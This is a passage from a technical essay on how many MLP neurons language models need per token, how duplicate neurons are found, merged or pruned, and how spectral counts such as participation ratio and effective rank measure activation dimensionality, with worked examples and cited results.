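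### Why the share falls while the number rises

All of those figures come from one model. To see how they change with model size, inneratom-ai fixed the budget at 2.9 percent and measured the share of neurons that 23 open models need on each token. The models have between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and 17 are dense, meaning they have no router and run every neuron on every token.

The share falls with size in all four dense families. In Gemma 3 it falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. The number of neurons, however, rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Both trends hold because the larger model has so many more neurons to begin with. Dividing each number by its share gives totals of about 37,000 and 1.33 million neurons, a 36-fold increase. The number needed therefore grows by a factor of

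$$36 \times \frac{21.5}{37.9} \approx 20.4$$

which agrees with the reported 20.5 up to rounding. For the number to stay at 14,000, the share would have had to fall to about 1 percent.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Rise per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 1.6× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 1.5× |
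| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 1.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 1.2× |

The last column, calculated from the nominal sizes, adjusts for the range of model sizes in each family, which is 100-fold for Gemma but only fourfold for Granite. Families still differ, and a model's size alone doesn't predict how many neurons it needs. For example, the 2B Granite model needs more neurons than the 7B OLMo model.

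The relative budget probably makes the rise look a little steeper than it is. Larger models have lower losses, so 2.9 percent gives them a smaller allowance in nats (0.058 at a loss of 2.0, compared with 0.087 at 3.0). If every model had the same allowance in nats, the largest ones could drop somewhat more neurons.

inneratom-ai presents the results as a reply to Cammarata's claim that neural networks are already clean. I think the share and the number answer different questions here.

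The falling share of neurons needed helps anyone trying to skip unnecessary computation. The number matters more for reading the neurons behind a prediction, and 286,000 neurons per token are far too many to read one by one. Neither figure is evidence about whether a typical neuron has a short description.

### The shared expert and the router

The 7.8 percent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B leaves out the shared expert, all of whose neurons stay on. With those included, inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons. The figures fit a shared expert of 512 neurons per layer:

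$$\frac{320 + 512}{4096 + 512} = \frac{832}{4608} \approx 18\%$$

When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12 percent of them, or about 550 per layer, were enough to stay within the same budget. The model evidently doesn't need many of the shared expert's neurons either, but it still needs more than 320 neurons.

All of these percentages also exclude the experts that the router doesn't choose. If a router picks 8 of 128 equal experts and pruning then keeps 12 percent of their neurons, the token uses only 0.75 percent of the layer's expert neurons. A dense model has no router, so its percentage isn't directly comparable.

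The router also affects how selective the neurons look, as inneratom-ai found in two other mixture-of-experts models. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) cites earlier studies that link routing to token identity, which makes this effect plausible. The effect matters more for interpreting the neurons than for the pruning result, because the loss rises by 2.9 percent whatever makes the neurons selective.

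### Other models and other pruning rules

Engineers had already been measuring much the same thing, which they called activation sparsity, mainly because a model that can skip neurons can run faster. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of various sizes. It used a top-p rule, which keeps the strongest activations until their absolute values add up to a fraction p of the total, so the number kept can vary from token to token instead of being fixed at k. With p = 0.8, a layer keeps two neurons if its activations are 5, 3, 1 and 1, but three if they are 3, 3, 2 and 2. In the paper's tests, top-k and top-p gave very similar trade-offs between sparsity and accuracy, while a rule that kept every activation above a fraction of the largest one sometimes did worse.

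Their budget was a 1 percent relative drop in average accuracy on nine question-answering and language tasks. They call the largest share of activations that a model can lose within this budget its critical sparsity. For Gemma 3 it rose from 50.2 percent in the 1B model to 74.1 percent in the 27B model. Multiplying the share that remains by the number of neurons gives the count per token:

| Model | Layers × neurons per layer | Share kept | Neurons kept per token |
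|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 × 6,912 | 49.8% | 89,000 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 × 10,240 | 41.4% | 144,000 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 × 15,360 | 30.5% | 225,000 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 × 21,504 | 25.9% | 345,000 |

With a different pruning rule and budget, larger models again need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. For the 27B model, the count is about a fifth higher than inneratom-ai's. The pattern is less regular in Qwen2.5, where the 3B model needs slightly fewer neurons than the 1.5B model, and the 14B model needs fewer than the 7B.

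The number of neurons a model needs also depends on the task. Szatkowski and colleagues found that LLaDA-8B, which generates text by gradually filling in masked tokens, could lose 83 percent of its activations on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. On WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun or blank refers to, it could lose only 51 percent, so it needed almost three times as many neurons as on PIQA. The number also depends on training. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B could lose 84 percent of its activations, ten points more than the version without instruction tuning.

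Ranking neurons by their gate values alone works less well than ranking them by their full activations. In the 27B Gemma model, Szatkowski and colleagues could zero only 53 percent of the gate values, compared with 74 percent of the full activations. A neuron's full activation is its gate value multiplied by its up value, so the gate value alone is a poor measure of how strongly the neuron is active.

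### Negative gate values and syntax

Another reason not to rely on the gate is that a negative gate value can carry information. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied the values that go into the nonlinearity, which in a gated layer are the gate values. They looked for neurons whose values over a text are distributed very differently from a bell curve. They call these Wasserstein neurons, after the distance they used to compare distributions. These neurons tend to give very different values for similar inputs. For instance, one in the model Pythia 1.4B separates "for" from "the", but often does this by making one value much more negative than the other.

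One experiment tested whether the negative values matter by setting them to zero in the top Wasserstein neurons of every layer and leaving the positive values unchanged. Doing this to 2 percent of neurons doubled perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Qwen3 8B was more robust, and doubling its perplexity required 5 percent.

As a control, Kong and colleagues made the same change to the neurons with the most bell-shaped distributions, increasing the number of neurons until perplexity rose as much as it had with 1 percent of Wasserstein neurons. This took between 20 and 50 percent of the neurons, depending on the model. Yet only the change to the Wasserstein neurons caused a large drop on two tests of grammar. The conference version of *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* adds that the control did more damage on tests unrelated to grammar. Two ways of pruning a model can therefore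 have the same effect on perplexity but harm different abilities, so an analyst who sets a loss budget should also test the abilities they care about.

Kong and colleagues changed the same neurons on every token, however strong their activations were, while top-k pruning removes only the weakest activations on each token. For example, a gate value of −1 and an up value of 10 give an activation of about −2.7, which top-k pruning might well keep. This difference may explain why their result seems to conflict with the small effect of zeroing the weakest 92 percent of expert activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

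### The neurons that one task needs

A model needs far fewer neurons for a single task. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". They measured the model's preference as the difference between the logits of "have" (correct) and "has" (incorrect). They used gradients to estimate each neuron's contribution to this difference and kept the neurons with the highest estimates. They replaced each remaining neuron's activation with its average over a dataset of similar sentences.

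Two measures evaluate the resulting set of neurons, or circuit. Faithfulness is the share of the preference that the circuit preserves on its own. If the logit difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with every neuron set to its average, and 3.6 with only the circuit left intact, faithfulness is 0.9. Completeness is the share that remains when only the circuit's neurons are set to their averages, and it should be close to 0. About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures.

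The critical sparsity that Szatkowski and colleagues report implies that Llama 3.1 8B needs about 221,000 of its 458,752 neurons on each token. The gap between this and the 200 that Arora and colleagues report is even larger than it looks, because they count a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. Five tokens give about 2.3 million combinations of neuron and position, and 200 is less than 0.01 percent of that total.

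Much of the gap comes from what the two experiments measure. A circuit for verb agreement only has to distinguish "have" from "has", even if the model no longer ranks either word above "banana". Pruning on ordinary text has to preserve the prediction of every next token. Replacing activations with their averages also contributes to the gap. If a neuron has an activation of 3 on every sentence in the dataset because a verb is about to follow, its average is also 3, and the replacement changes nothing. The neuron is therefore left out of the circuit, even though setting it to zero could ruin the prediction.

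A circuit for one prompt can also be small. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues counted 257 neurons whose influence passed a threshold of 0.5 percent of the total score they were explaining. Unlike the circuit for verbs, this count doesn't show that the neurons would be enough on their own. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that in a small model built for interpretability, a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce the prediction for a prompt.

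Training can also make the circuit for a given task smaller. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* compares models with the same pretraining loss and finds that the circuits needed to reach a given loss on a task are about 16 times smaller in models whose weights are mostly zero.

The size of a circuit doesn't measure how many neurons take part in the task. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), different groups of neurons can each be sufficient. In *Sparse Transformer*, removing a small circuit that reproduced the prediction sometimes left much of the target word's probability intact, which suggests that other neurons also support that word. If two separate groups of 100 neurons can each do a task, the smallest sufficient circuit has 100 neurons even though 200 are involved.

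### From one token to a whole corpus

Over a whole corpus, the count rises again because the model needs different neurons on different tokens. Suppose it needs 12 percent of a layer's neurons on each token, chosen independently. The share of neurons not needed on any of n tokens is 0.88ⁿ, or about 0.2 percent after 50 tokens. The sets of neurons needed on real tokens overlap much more, so the count grows more slowly, but it can still approach the full layer. It did so even for k = 10 in the stricter test by Ye and colleagues, which nearly every neuron passed.

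The same arithmetic applies to tasks. Ten tasks that each need 100 neurons need 1,000 in total if their circuits don't overlap, and 100 if they all use the same circuit. An analyst therefore can't work out how much of a layer the model uses by adding up the counts for individual tasks, unless they also measure the overlap.

Top-k pruning can also overstate how many neurons compute different things, because it keeps both neurons in a duplicate pair if they are strongly active. The count on each token, whether low or high, therefore doesn't show whether a layer has redundant neurons.

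## Finding duplicate neurons and removing them

The usual measure of whether two neurons are duplicates is the Pearson correlation r between their activations, which runs from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of one neuron's variance that a straight-line fit to the other explains. Correlation clustering computes r for every pair of neurons over a corpus, groups the neurons whose correlation is above a threshold, and removes all but one neuron from each group. The analyst then measures how much the loss rises. A layer of 12,288 neurons has about 75 million pairs, which a computer can handle easily. Correlations can be misleading for neurons that rarely fire. Two neurons that each fire once in the corpus, on the same token, have a correlation of 1 even if they behave differently on other text.

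### Why the output vectors matter

Removing one of two duplicate neurons requires adding its output vector to the other's. Srinivas and Babu (2015), in *Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks*, called this step surgery, and their method failed completely without it. With surgery, they removed 420 of the 500 neurons in one layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits, and accuracy fell only from 99.06 to 98.35 percent.

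Most pairs are not exact duplicates. Suppose the best straight-line fit is a_2 ≈ c·a_1 + b. The analyst deletes neuron 2, changes neuron 1's output vector to v_1 + c·v_2, and adds the constant vector b·v_2 to the layer's output. The average squared error is then

$$(1-r^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(a_2)\,\lVert v_2\rVert^2$$

so at r = 0.9 the merge loses 19 percent of the variance in what neuron 2 adds.

The effect of merging two highly correlated neurons depends on their output vectors. Suppose neuron 1 has activations of 10, 20, 30 and 40 on four tokens, and neuron 2 has 11, 19, 31 and 39, a correlation of 0.997. Merging replaces neuron 2's activation with a linear fit from neuron 1's. If both neurons have the output vector u, they add 21u, 39u, 61u and 79u, and merging hardly changes this. But if neuron 2's output vector is −u, the pair adds only the small difference between the two activations,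 which is −u, u, −u and u. After the merge it adds −0.6u, −0.2u, 0.2u and 0.6u, which loses the alternating pattern and 80 percent of the variance.

It therefore makes sense to compare neurons' output weights as well as their activations. *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) found output weights useful for grouping similar neurons in small networks. For language models, *Supernodes and Halos* (2026) correlates neurons' estimated contributions to the loss and counts only positive correlations as redundancy.

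Strong duplicates may be uncommon in language models. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) compared random groups of neurons in five pretrained models and found average correlations near zero. This is weak evidence because if every neuron in a layer of 3,072 had one exact duplicate and no other correlations, the average over all pairs would still be only 0.0003. Each neuron's highest correlation with any other neuron would be more informative.

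Neurons can also substitute for each other without being duplicates in the same layer. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons, each in a different layer, that are involved in using "an" before a vowel. The experiment ablated the other MLP neurons in those layers, except some that are always on, and then removed every combination of the six. Removing any one of them, even the strongest, left the model's predictions close to the original. As with exact duplicates, ablating these neurons one at a time would hide their importance, but merging neurons within a layer could not combine them.

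### BERT, XLNet and image models

Older work estimated much higher redundancy. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) applied correlation clustering to BERT and XLNet. They concluded that 85 percent of BERT's neurons and 92 percent of XLNet's were redundant in general. For a given task, they could remove at least 92 percent of the neurons.

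However, their "neurons" were the coordinates of the output vectors of the embedding layer and the 12 layers after it (13 × 768 = 9,984 in total), not the hidden units of MLP layers. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so a coordinate often has similar values in neighbouring layers, and counting it 13 times automatically creates some redundancy. Consistent with this, about 95 percent of the clusters at a stricter threshold contained neurons from the same layer or adjacent layers.

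The threshold behind the 85 percent figure was also loose. Dalvi and colleagues defined the distance between two neurons as 1 − |r| and used a cut-off of 0.7, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.3. At that level, one neuron explains 9 percent of another's variance. They then kept a random neuron from each cluster and trained new classifiers on those neurons for tasks such as labelling parts of speech. A new classifier can learn to use whatever information is left, but the later layers of a language model have fixed weights and can't adapt, so the result doesn't measure how much the model's own loss would rise if the other neurons were removed.

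For some models, it hardly matters which units one keeps. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on a random 20 percent of the 2,048 units in the penultimate layer of ResNet50, an image model. On a task with ten kinds of object, its accuracy was within 5 percent of that of a classifier trained on the full layer. The share of units they could drop depended heavily on the task. To keep 90 percent of the full layer's performance, they could drop 90 percent of the units on the ten-object task but only 20 percent on a task with 102 kinds of flower. These results come from image models with newly trained classifiers, so the percentages don't carry over to the MLP layers of language models.

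Nanda and colleagues found that, above a certain k, k random units did about as well as the top k principal components. This is possible because units can share signals. For example, if 2,000 units are different mixtures of the same 100 signals, almost any 100 of those units are enough to reconstruct the rest. Comparing neurons in pairs would miss this redundancy, because no two units need to be strongly correlated.

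### Merging many neurons at once

A better test is to predict each deleted neuron from all the kept ones. *FastForward Pruning* (2025) does this with ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. For a deleted neuron p and a set R of kept neurons, it chooses the coefficients s_ip that minimise

$$\sum_{\text{tokens}}\Big(a_p-\sum_{i\in R}s_{ip}\,a_i\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{i\in R}s_{ip}^2$$

The output vector of each kept neuron i then becomes v_i plus the sum of s_ip·v_p over the deleted neurons p. The result is an ordinary, narrower layer. Simpler methods replace each cluster with its average, but *GRAIL* (2026) points out that this average may poorly match how the neurons behave on real text.

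Verma, Murray and Duh (2026), in *DOTRESIZE*, use optimal transport, a technique for moving quantities from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Their "neurons" are also coordinates of the residual stream (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B), so the method narrows the stream and leaves the number of MLP hidden units unchanged. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on 128 samples of text and record the value of every coordinate on every token.
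2. Choose which coordinates to keep, for example those with the largest values.
3. For each original coordinate i and kept coordinate j, add up the absolute differences between their values. This is the cost C_ij.
4. Find the transport map T that minimises the total of T_ij·C_ij, with a term that encourages each coordinate to spread over several targets. All the original coordinates send the same amount, and all the kept ones receive the same amount.
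5. Apply T to the weights that write to the stream and an approximate inverse to the weights that read from it, with an adjustment for the normalisation between them.

Suppose we keep coordinates 1 and 3 out of four. Each of the four sends a quarter of the total, and each kept coordinate receives half. If 2 resembles 1 and 4 resembles 3, the optimal plan, ignoring the spreading term, merges them in those pairs. But if 1, 2 and 4 are all alike, coordinate 1 can take only two of them, so the other has to merge with coordinate 3, which it doesn't resemble. Ridge regression doesn't require the kept coordinates to receive equal shares.

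Merging recovered much, but not all, of what deletion lost. Llama 3.1 8B has a perplexity of 6.24 on Wikipedia text. Deleting the smallest 20 percent of coordinates raised this to 29.33, while merging them into the rest raised it to 16.57. At 30 percent, the figures were 108.23 and 36.20. Merging helped less when Verma and colleagues first rotated the stream to its principal components. At 20 percent, perplexity was then 11.25 with deletion and 10.24 with merging. On the 70B model, the same change lowered average accuracy from 71.5 to 67.4 percent.

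The method can't be applied directly to MLP neurons. The inverse map can approximately undo a mixture of residual stream coordinates, but an MLP neuron has a nonlinear function between its input weights and its output vector. Mixing the input weights therefore changes what the neurons compute, and in general no later matrix can undo this. The ridge regression method avoids the problem by changing only the output vectors.

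### Deleting neurons without retraining

Most pruning methods for current models don't look for duplicates. They delete the neurons that contribute least. Lim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming*, score each neuron by the average squared length of the vector it adds:

$$s_j=\mathbb{E}[a_j^2]\,\lVert v_j\rVert^2$$

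They prune only the layers that change the direction of the residual stream least. In Qwen3-14B, they cut 14 of the 40 layers from 17,408 neurons to 6,656 each, which removes 62 percent of the neurons in those layers and 22 percent overall. Pruning 18 layers this way removes 28 percent overall.

| Accuracy of Qwen3-14B | Full model | 22% of neurons removed | 28% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 72.2% | 64.4% | 56.7% |
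| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 62.3% | 49.7% | 42.8% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 93.5% | 90.2% | 88.0% |
| Average of five tests | 76.7% | 68.3% | 65.1% |

These averages were the best among the seven pruning methods compared, but they still reflect a substantial loss. Another model, Magistral Small, fell from 70.3 to 45.7 percent at the larger budget.

The score treats neurons separately. If neurons i and j have correlated activations and similar output vectors, removing both does more damage than the sum of their scores, by 2E[a_i a_j] v_i·v_j. Lim and colleagues also tried including these terms when choosing neurons, and the average accuracy on three tests was 68.1 percent with or without them. Interactions between the deleted neurons evidently didn't matter much, which is some evidence against widespread duplication among them.

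The choice of text for calculating the scores mattered far more. The scores are normally calculated on the model's own solutions to mathematics problems. When Wikipedia text was used instead, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 64.4 percent to zero. Many of the neurons that contribute little on Wikipedia must therefore be essential for mathematics, so they are not true duplicates, which could be removed without harming performance on either kind of text.

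Choosing which neurons to remove without running the model on any text is risky. Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, scored neurons in Llama 3.2 by the range of their input weights. Deleting the lowest-scoring 10 percent in the 1B model raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 54 percent, and choosing neurons by three other scores based only on weights did much worse. With 40 percent of its neurons gone, the 1B model had lost factual knowledge and mathematical ability, but its result on a test of following instructions rose from 10.4 to 15.2 percent. Both results are so low that the improvement may not mean much.

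### Why deletion costs more than skipping

Per-token pruning can skip most neurons with little loss in performance because it can skip different ones on each token. Deletion removes the same neurons for every token, including some that matter only occasionally.

Averaging over tokens can rank a neuron that fires rarely but strongly below one that adds little on every token. If the score is the mean squared length of the vector a neuron adds, a neuron that adds a vector of length 10 on one token in a thousand scores 100/1000 = 0.1, while one that adds a vector of length 0.5 on every token scores 0.25. Permanent pruning would delete the rare neuron first, although the vector it adds when it fires is 20 times as long. Top-k pruning would keep the rare neuron on the token where it fires and skip it on the others.

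*Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis* (2025) reports that most neurons in Llama 2 7B are active on few tokens, while a smaller group is consistently active. That group is not enough by itself, and no other small fixed set would work for every input. *Polar Sparsity* (2025) reports that in early layers of OPT-66B, under 1 percent of neurons are active on an average token, but the number needed grows as the model processes more texts at once, especially in deeper layers. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) notes that even when a method skips only about 10 percent of neurons per token, few stay active throughout a long sequence.

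### Deleting neurons and retraining

With enough retraining, a model can lose half of its MLP neurons and keep most of its ability. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral pruned its 24B model to 14B. Both models have 40 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions, but the smaller one has 16,384 neurons per layer instead of 32,768. Each neuron has three weight vectors of 5,120 numbers, so halving the neurons accounts for the 10 billion weights removed. Mistral then trained the smaller model to match the larger one's predictions, a technique called distillation. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 81.0 to 79.4 percent. Accuracy on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, fell further, from 79.3 to 74.9 percent, while a mathematics score rose from 55.8 to 67.6, presumably because of the extra training.

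Retraining on this scale takes a lot of compute. Mistral used 1 to 3 trillion tokens for models in the family, and *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports about 360 billion for the main stage after width pruning. Shorter retraining recovers less. *ShortOPD* (2026) removed 21 to 30 percent of the weights by narrowing the models and sometimes also dropping layers. This cut the average score on text generation to 16 to 20. A short run of distillation raised it to 51 to 59, or 69 to 78 percent of the original models' scores.

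A good result after retraining doesn't prove that the deleted neurons were redundant, because the remaining neurons may have learned to replace them. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a pruned model benefits from its inherited weights. They trained a model with the design of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 billion tokens, halved it and retrained it on 50 billion. One pruning method cut each MLP layer from 14,336 neurons to 6,656 and also removed attention heads. The retrained model averaged 66.5 percent on eight tests, compared with 57.7 percent for a model of the same shape trained from scratch on the same 50 billion tokens. The model trained from scratch reached 65.1 percent when it was given all 250 billion tokens. Another method narrowed both the MLP layers and the residual stream, and its pruned model scored 66.3 percent, slightly below the 67.5 percent reached by training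 from scratch on the full 250 billion. The inherited neurons mainly reduced the training needed. A narrow layer could learn nearly the same abilities without them, even though deleting neurons from a trained wide layer does immediate damage.

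## Measuring how many dimensions activations and outputs occupy

When many neurons in a layer are different mixtures of a few signals, counting the dimensions that the layer's activations occupy detects this redundancy, which comparing neurons in pairs misses.

The number of dimensions that activations occupy is separate from the number of neurons that fire on each token. Suppose every token activates exactly one of 100 neurons, with each neuron equally likely. Top-k pruning would keep one neuron per token, yet the activations vary along 99 dimensions. If all 100 neurons instead rise and fall together, they are all active at once, but the activations vary along a single dimension.

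Researchers can measure how many dimensions an MLP layer's hidden activations occupy, or how many its output occupies. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP layer has 14,336 hidden activations per token and an output of 4,096 numbers. The two measurements can differ a lot, and most papers report only one.

### From activations to a spectrum

1. Run the model on varied text and record one vector per token, either the hidden activations or the layer's output.
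2. Subtract the average vector from every vector.
3. Look for a few extreme vectors, decide whether to keep them, and write down the rule.
4. Find the principal components and list the variance along each, from largest to smallest: λ₁, λ₂ and so on. This list is the spectrum.
5. Summarise the spectrum with one or more counts.

Without centring, activations can look almost one-dimensional. Suppose they have a variance of 1 in each of ten dimensions, and their average is a vector of length 10. The direction of the average then accounts for 101 of the total mean squared length of 110, or 92 percent, although the tokens vary equally in all ten dimensions. Comparisons between two places in a layer should also use the same tokens for both, as *NerVE* (Jha and Reagen, 2026) does. Otherwise a difference between the texts could look like an effect of the layer.

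### One spectrum, three counts

The simplest summary is the number of components needed to reach a share q of the variance:

$$K_q=\min\Big\{K:\ \sum_{k\le K}\lambda_k\ \ge\ q\sum_k\lambda_k\Big\}$$

The participation ratio needs no threshold:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_k\lambda_k\big)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}$$

Effective rank uses the singular values σ_k of the centred data, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances. It turns them into shares and takes the exponential of their entropy:

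$$\mathrm{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

If n components have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio and the effective rank both equal n. They differ when the nonzero variances are unequal.

Take a spectrum with one component of variance 90 and ten of variance 1. The total is 100, and the ten largest components hold 99, so ten components account for 99 percent of the variance. The participation ratio is

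$$\frac{100^2}{90^2+10\times1^2}=\frac{10{,}000}{8{,}110}\approx1.2$$

The effective rank is computed from the singular values, which are proportional to √90 ≈ 9.49 for the large component and 1 for each of the ten small ones. These sum to 19.49, so the large component's share is 0.487 and each small one's is 0.051. The entropy of these shares is 1.874, and the effective rank is its exponential, about 6.5.

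The answers differ because each count gives the small components a different weight. The participation ratio squares the variance shares, so the large component contributes 0.81 to the sum and the ten small ones contribute 0.001 in total. Effective rank uses standard deviations, so the large component is 9.5 times the size of each small one instead of 90 times, and the ten small ones make up 51 percent of the total. The threshold count depends mostly on the threshold. For this spectrum, it is one component at 90 percent of the variance, six at 95 percent and ten at 99 percent.

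Effective rank is also very sensitive to weak directions. Adding 100 directions with a variance of 0.01 each raises the total variance by 1 percent. The participation ratio rises from 1.2 to 1.3 and the 99 percent count from 10 to 11, but the effective rank rises from 6.5 to 31. A high effective rank can therefore come from many directions that each have very little variance.

To make matters more confusing, some papers calculate the entropy from shares of variance instead of shares of the singular values. Jha and Reagen call this version the soft rank, and it gives 1.7 for the worked spectrum. They call the participation ratio the hard rank. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, treat both as cases of one formula, in which q_k is component k's share of the variance:

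$$R_\alpha=\Big(\sum_k q_k^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Setting α = 2 gives the participation ratio, and letting α approach 1 gives the soft rank. A larger α gives more weight to the dominant components. R_α never rises as α increases, so the soft rank is always at least as large as the participation ratio.

### The outputs of attention and MLP layers

The best-known measurements of layer outputs are in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. The researchers collected 10 million attention outputs and 10 million MLP outputs from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B (layer 15, counting from zero), using text from SlimPajama, a large English corpus. They centred the vectors and excluded any whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean length. The effective rank was about 60 percent of the 4,096 dimensions for attention outputs and about 90 percent for MLP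 outputs.

Ten million vectors seem to be enough to measure effective rank, since five separate samples of attention outputs had an average effective rank of 2,523 with a standard deviation of only 0.4. Much smaller samples would underestimate the number of dimensions. For example, if a layer's outputs were normally distributed with equal variance in all 4,096 dimensions, the participation ratio would be about 2,048 in a sample of 4,096 independent tokens and 4,094 in a sample of 10 million.

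The 90 percent figure varies between models. The same researchers also report effective ranks for the middle layers of several others, shown here as shares of each model's width:

| Model | Text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SlimPajama | 67% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia 160M | SlimPajama | 57% | 77% | 86% |
| Pythia 2.8B | SlimPajama | 65% | 88% | 91% |
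| Qwen3-4B | SlimPajama | 44% | 58% | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 58% | 87% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | Code | 59% | 85% | 49% |

The MLP output has a higher effective rank than the attention output in every row, so this difference looks robust. But the effective rank of Qwen3-4B's MLP output is 58 percent, about the same as that of Llama's attention output. Effective rank also varies by layer, and is lower for the MLP outputs of Llama's last two layers than for those of earlier layers.

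A layer can have an effective rank of 90 percent even when a small share of its directions holds much of the variance. For example, if ten directions in a 100-dimensional layer have three times the standard deviation of the other ninety, each has nine times the variance, and together the ten hold half the total. The effective rank is still 91, while the participation ratio is 36. The figures for Llama are therefore compatible with a fairly concentrated spectrum, and a paper that reported participation ratios for the same layer might well describe it as low-rank.

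The researchers also tested how many dimensions the model needs. They kept only the top K components of a layer's output, ran the rest of the model, and calculated

$$\text{fraction of loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_K}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{full}}}$$

where L_zero is the loss with the whole output set to zero. Recovering 99 percent took 39.1 percent of the dimensions for attention outputs and 95.3 percent for MLP outputs, or about 3,900 of the 4,096. How strict a standard this is depends on how much damage the zeroing does, which varies from layer to layer.

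This is better evidence than the effective rank that the MLP layer uses most of its output space, because it measures an effect on predictions. If the weakest directions contained only noise, the model could do without far more than 5 percent of them. However, the directions were removed in order of variance, and the model might need fewer if they were chosen by their effect on the loss. The result also covers the prediction of all kinds of text, and a single task may need only a few directions.

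### Hidden activations and the layer's output

The output's spectrum depends on the output vectors as well as the hidden activations. If C is the covariance matrix of the hidden activations, which holds the variance of each neuron and the covariance of every pair, the covariance matrix of the output is

$$C_{\text{out}}=W_{\text{out}}^{\top}\,C\,W_{\text{out}}$$

The output can't vary along more directions than the hidden activations, but its variance can be spread more evenly. Suppose two independent neurons have variances of 100 and 1, and their output vectors are at right angles, with lengths of 0.1 and 1. The hidden activations have a participation ratio of 1.02. The output has a variance of 1 in both directions, so its participation ratio is 2. The output's variance can also be more concentrated than that of the hidden activations, as in the layer whose four neurons all write along the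 same line.

Dimension counts based on hidden activations depend on the partly arbitrary scale of each neuron, as fixed firing thresholds do. If ten independent neurons each have a variance of 1, making one neuron's activation ten times as large and its output vector a tenth as long cuts the participation ratio of the hidden activations from 10 to 1.2 without changing the layer's output. Multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector before computing the spectrum removes this dependence. Without this correction, comparing these counts between models with different training is risky.

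The nonlinearity also changes how many dimensions the activations occupy. In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen compared spectra before and after the nonlinearity in GPT-2 and Llama-style models they trained. In a standard GPT-2, the participation ratio was higher after the nonlinearity throughout training. The largest increases, 20-fold to 300-fold, came in the first two layers of ReLU models without normalisation layers, where the inputs to the nonlinearity had collapsed onto very few directions. Measuring only those inputs would greatly underestimate the dimensionality of the hidden activations.

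Higher participation ratios mostly went with lower loss in these experiments, both during training and between models of different widths. An exception occurred among models with constrained MLP weights. One constraint gave a participation ratio above 600 and a perplexity of 3.12, while another gave a ratio of about 200 and a lower perplexity of 3.00.

A low effective rank does not mean that a model can skip many neurons. Szatkowski and colleagues found that the effective rank of hidden activations, as a share of the layer's width, falls as Gemma and Llama models get larger. This fits their finding that larger models tolerate zeroing a larger share of activations. But the gate values had about the same effective rank as the full activations, even though the models tolerated zeroing far fewer of them.

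### How the count changes with width

Making an MLP layer wider gives its hidden activations more dimensions to occupy, and researchers have tested how many of these the model uses. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, trained small Llama-style models with eight different MLP widths, from one to eight times the width of the residual stream. They measured the hidden activations after the nonlinearity. For the model with a residual stream of 768 dimensions and a nominal size of 130 million parameters, they found:

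| MLP width as a multiple of 768 | 1 | 2 | 2.67 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 14 | 30 | 32 | 25 | 50 | 31 | 76 | 53 |
| Soft rank | 135 | 442 | 525 | 582 | 1,184 | 964 | 1,521 | 1,257 |

The widest layer has 6,144 neurons. Its participation ratio is less than 1 percent of that width, while its soft rank is about 20 percent, close to the percentage in the narrowest layer.

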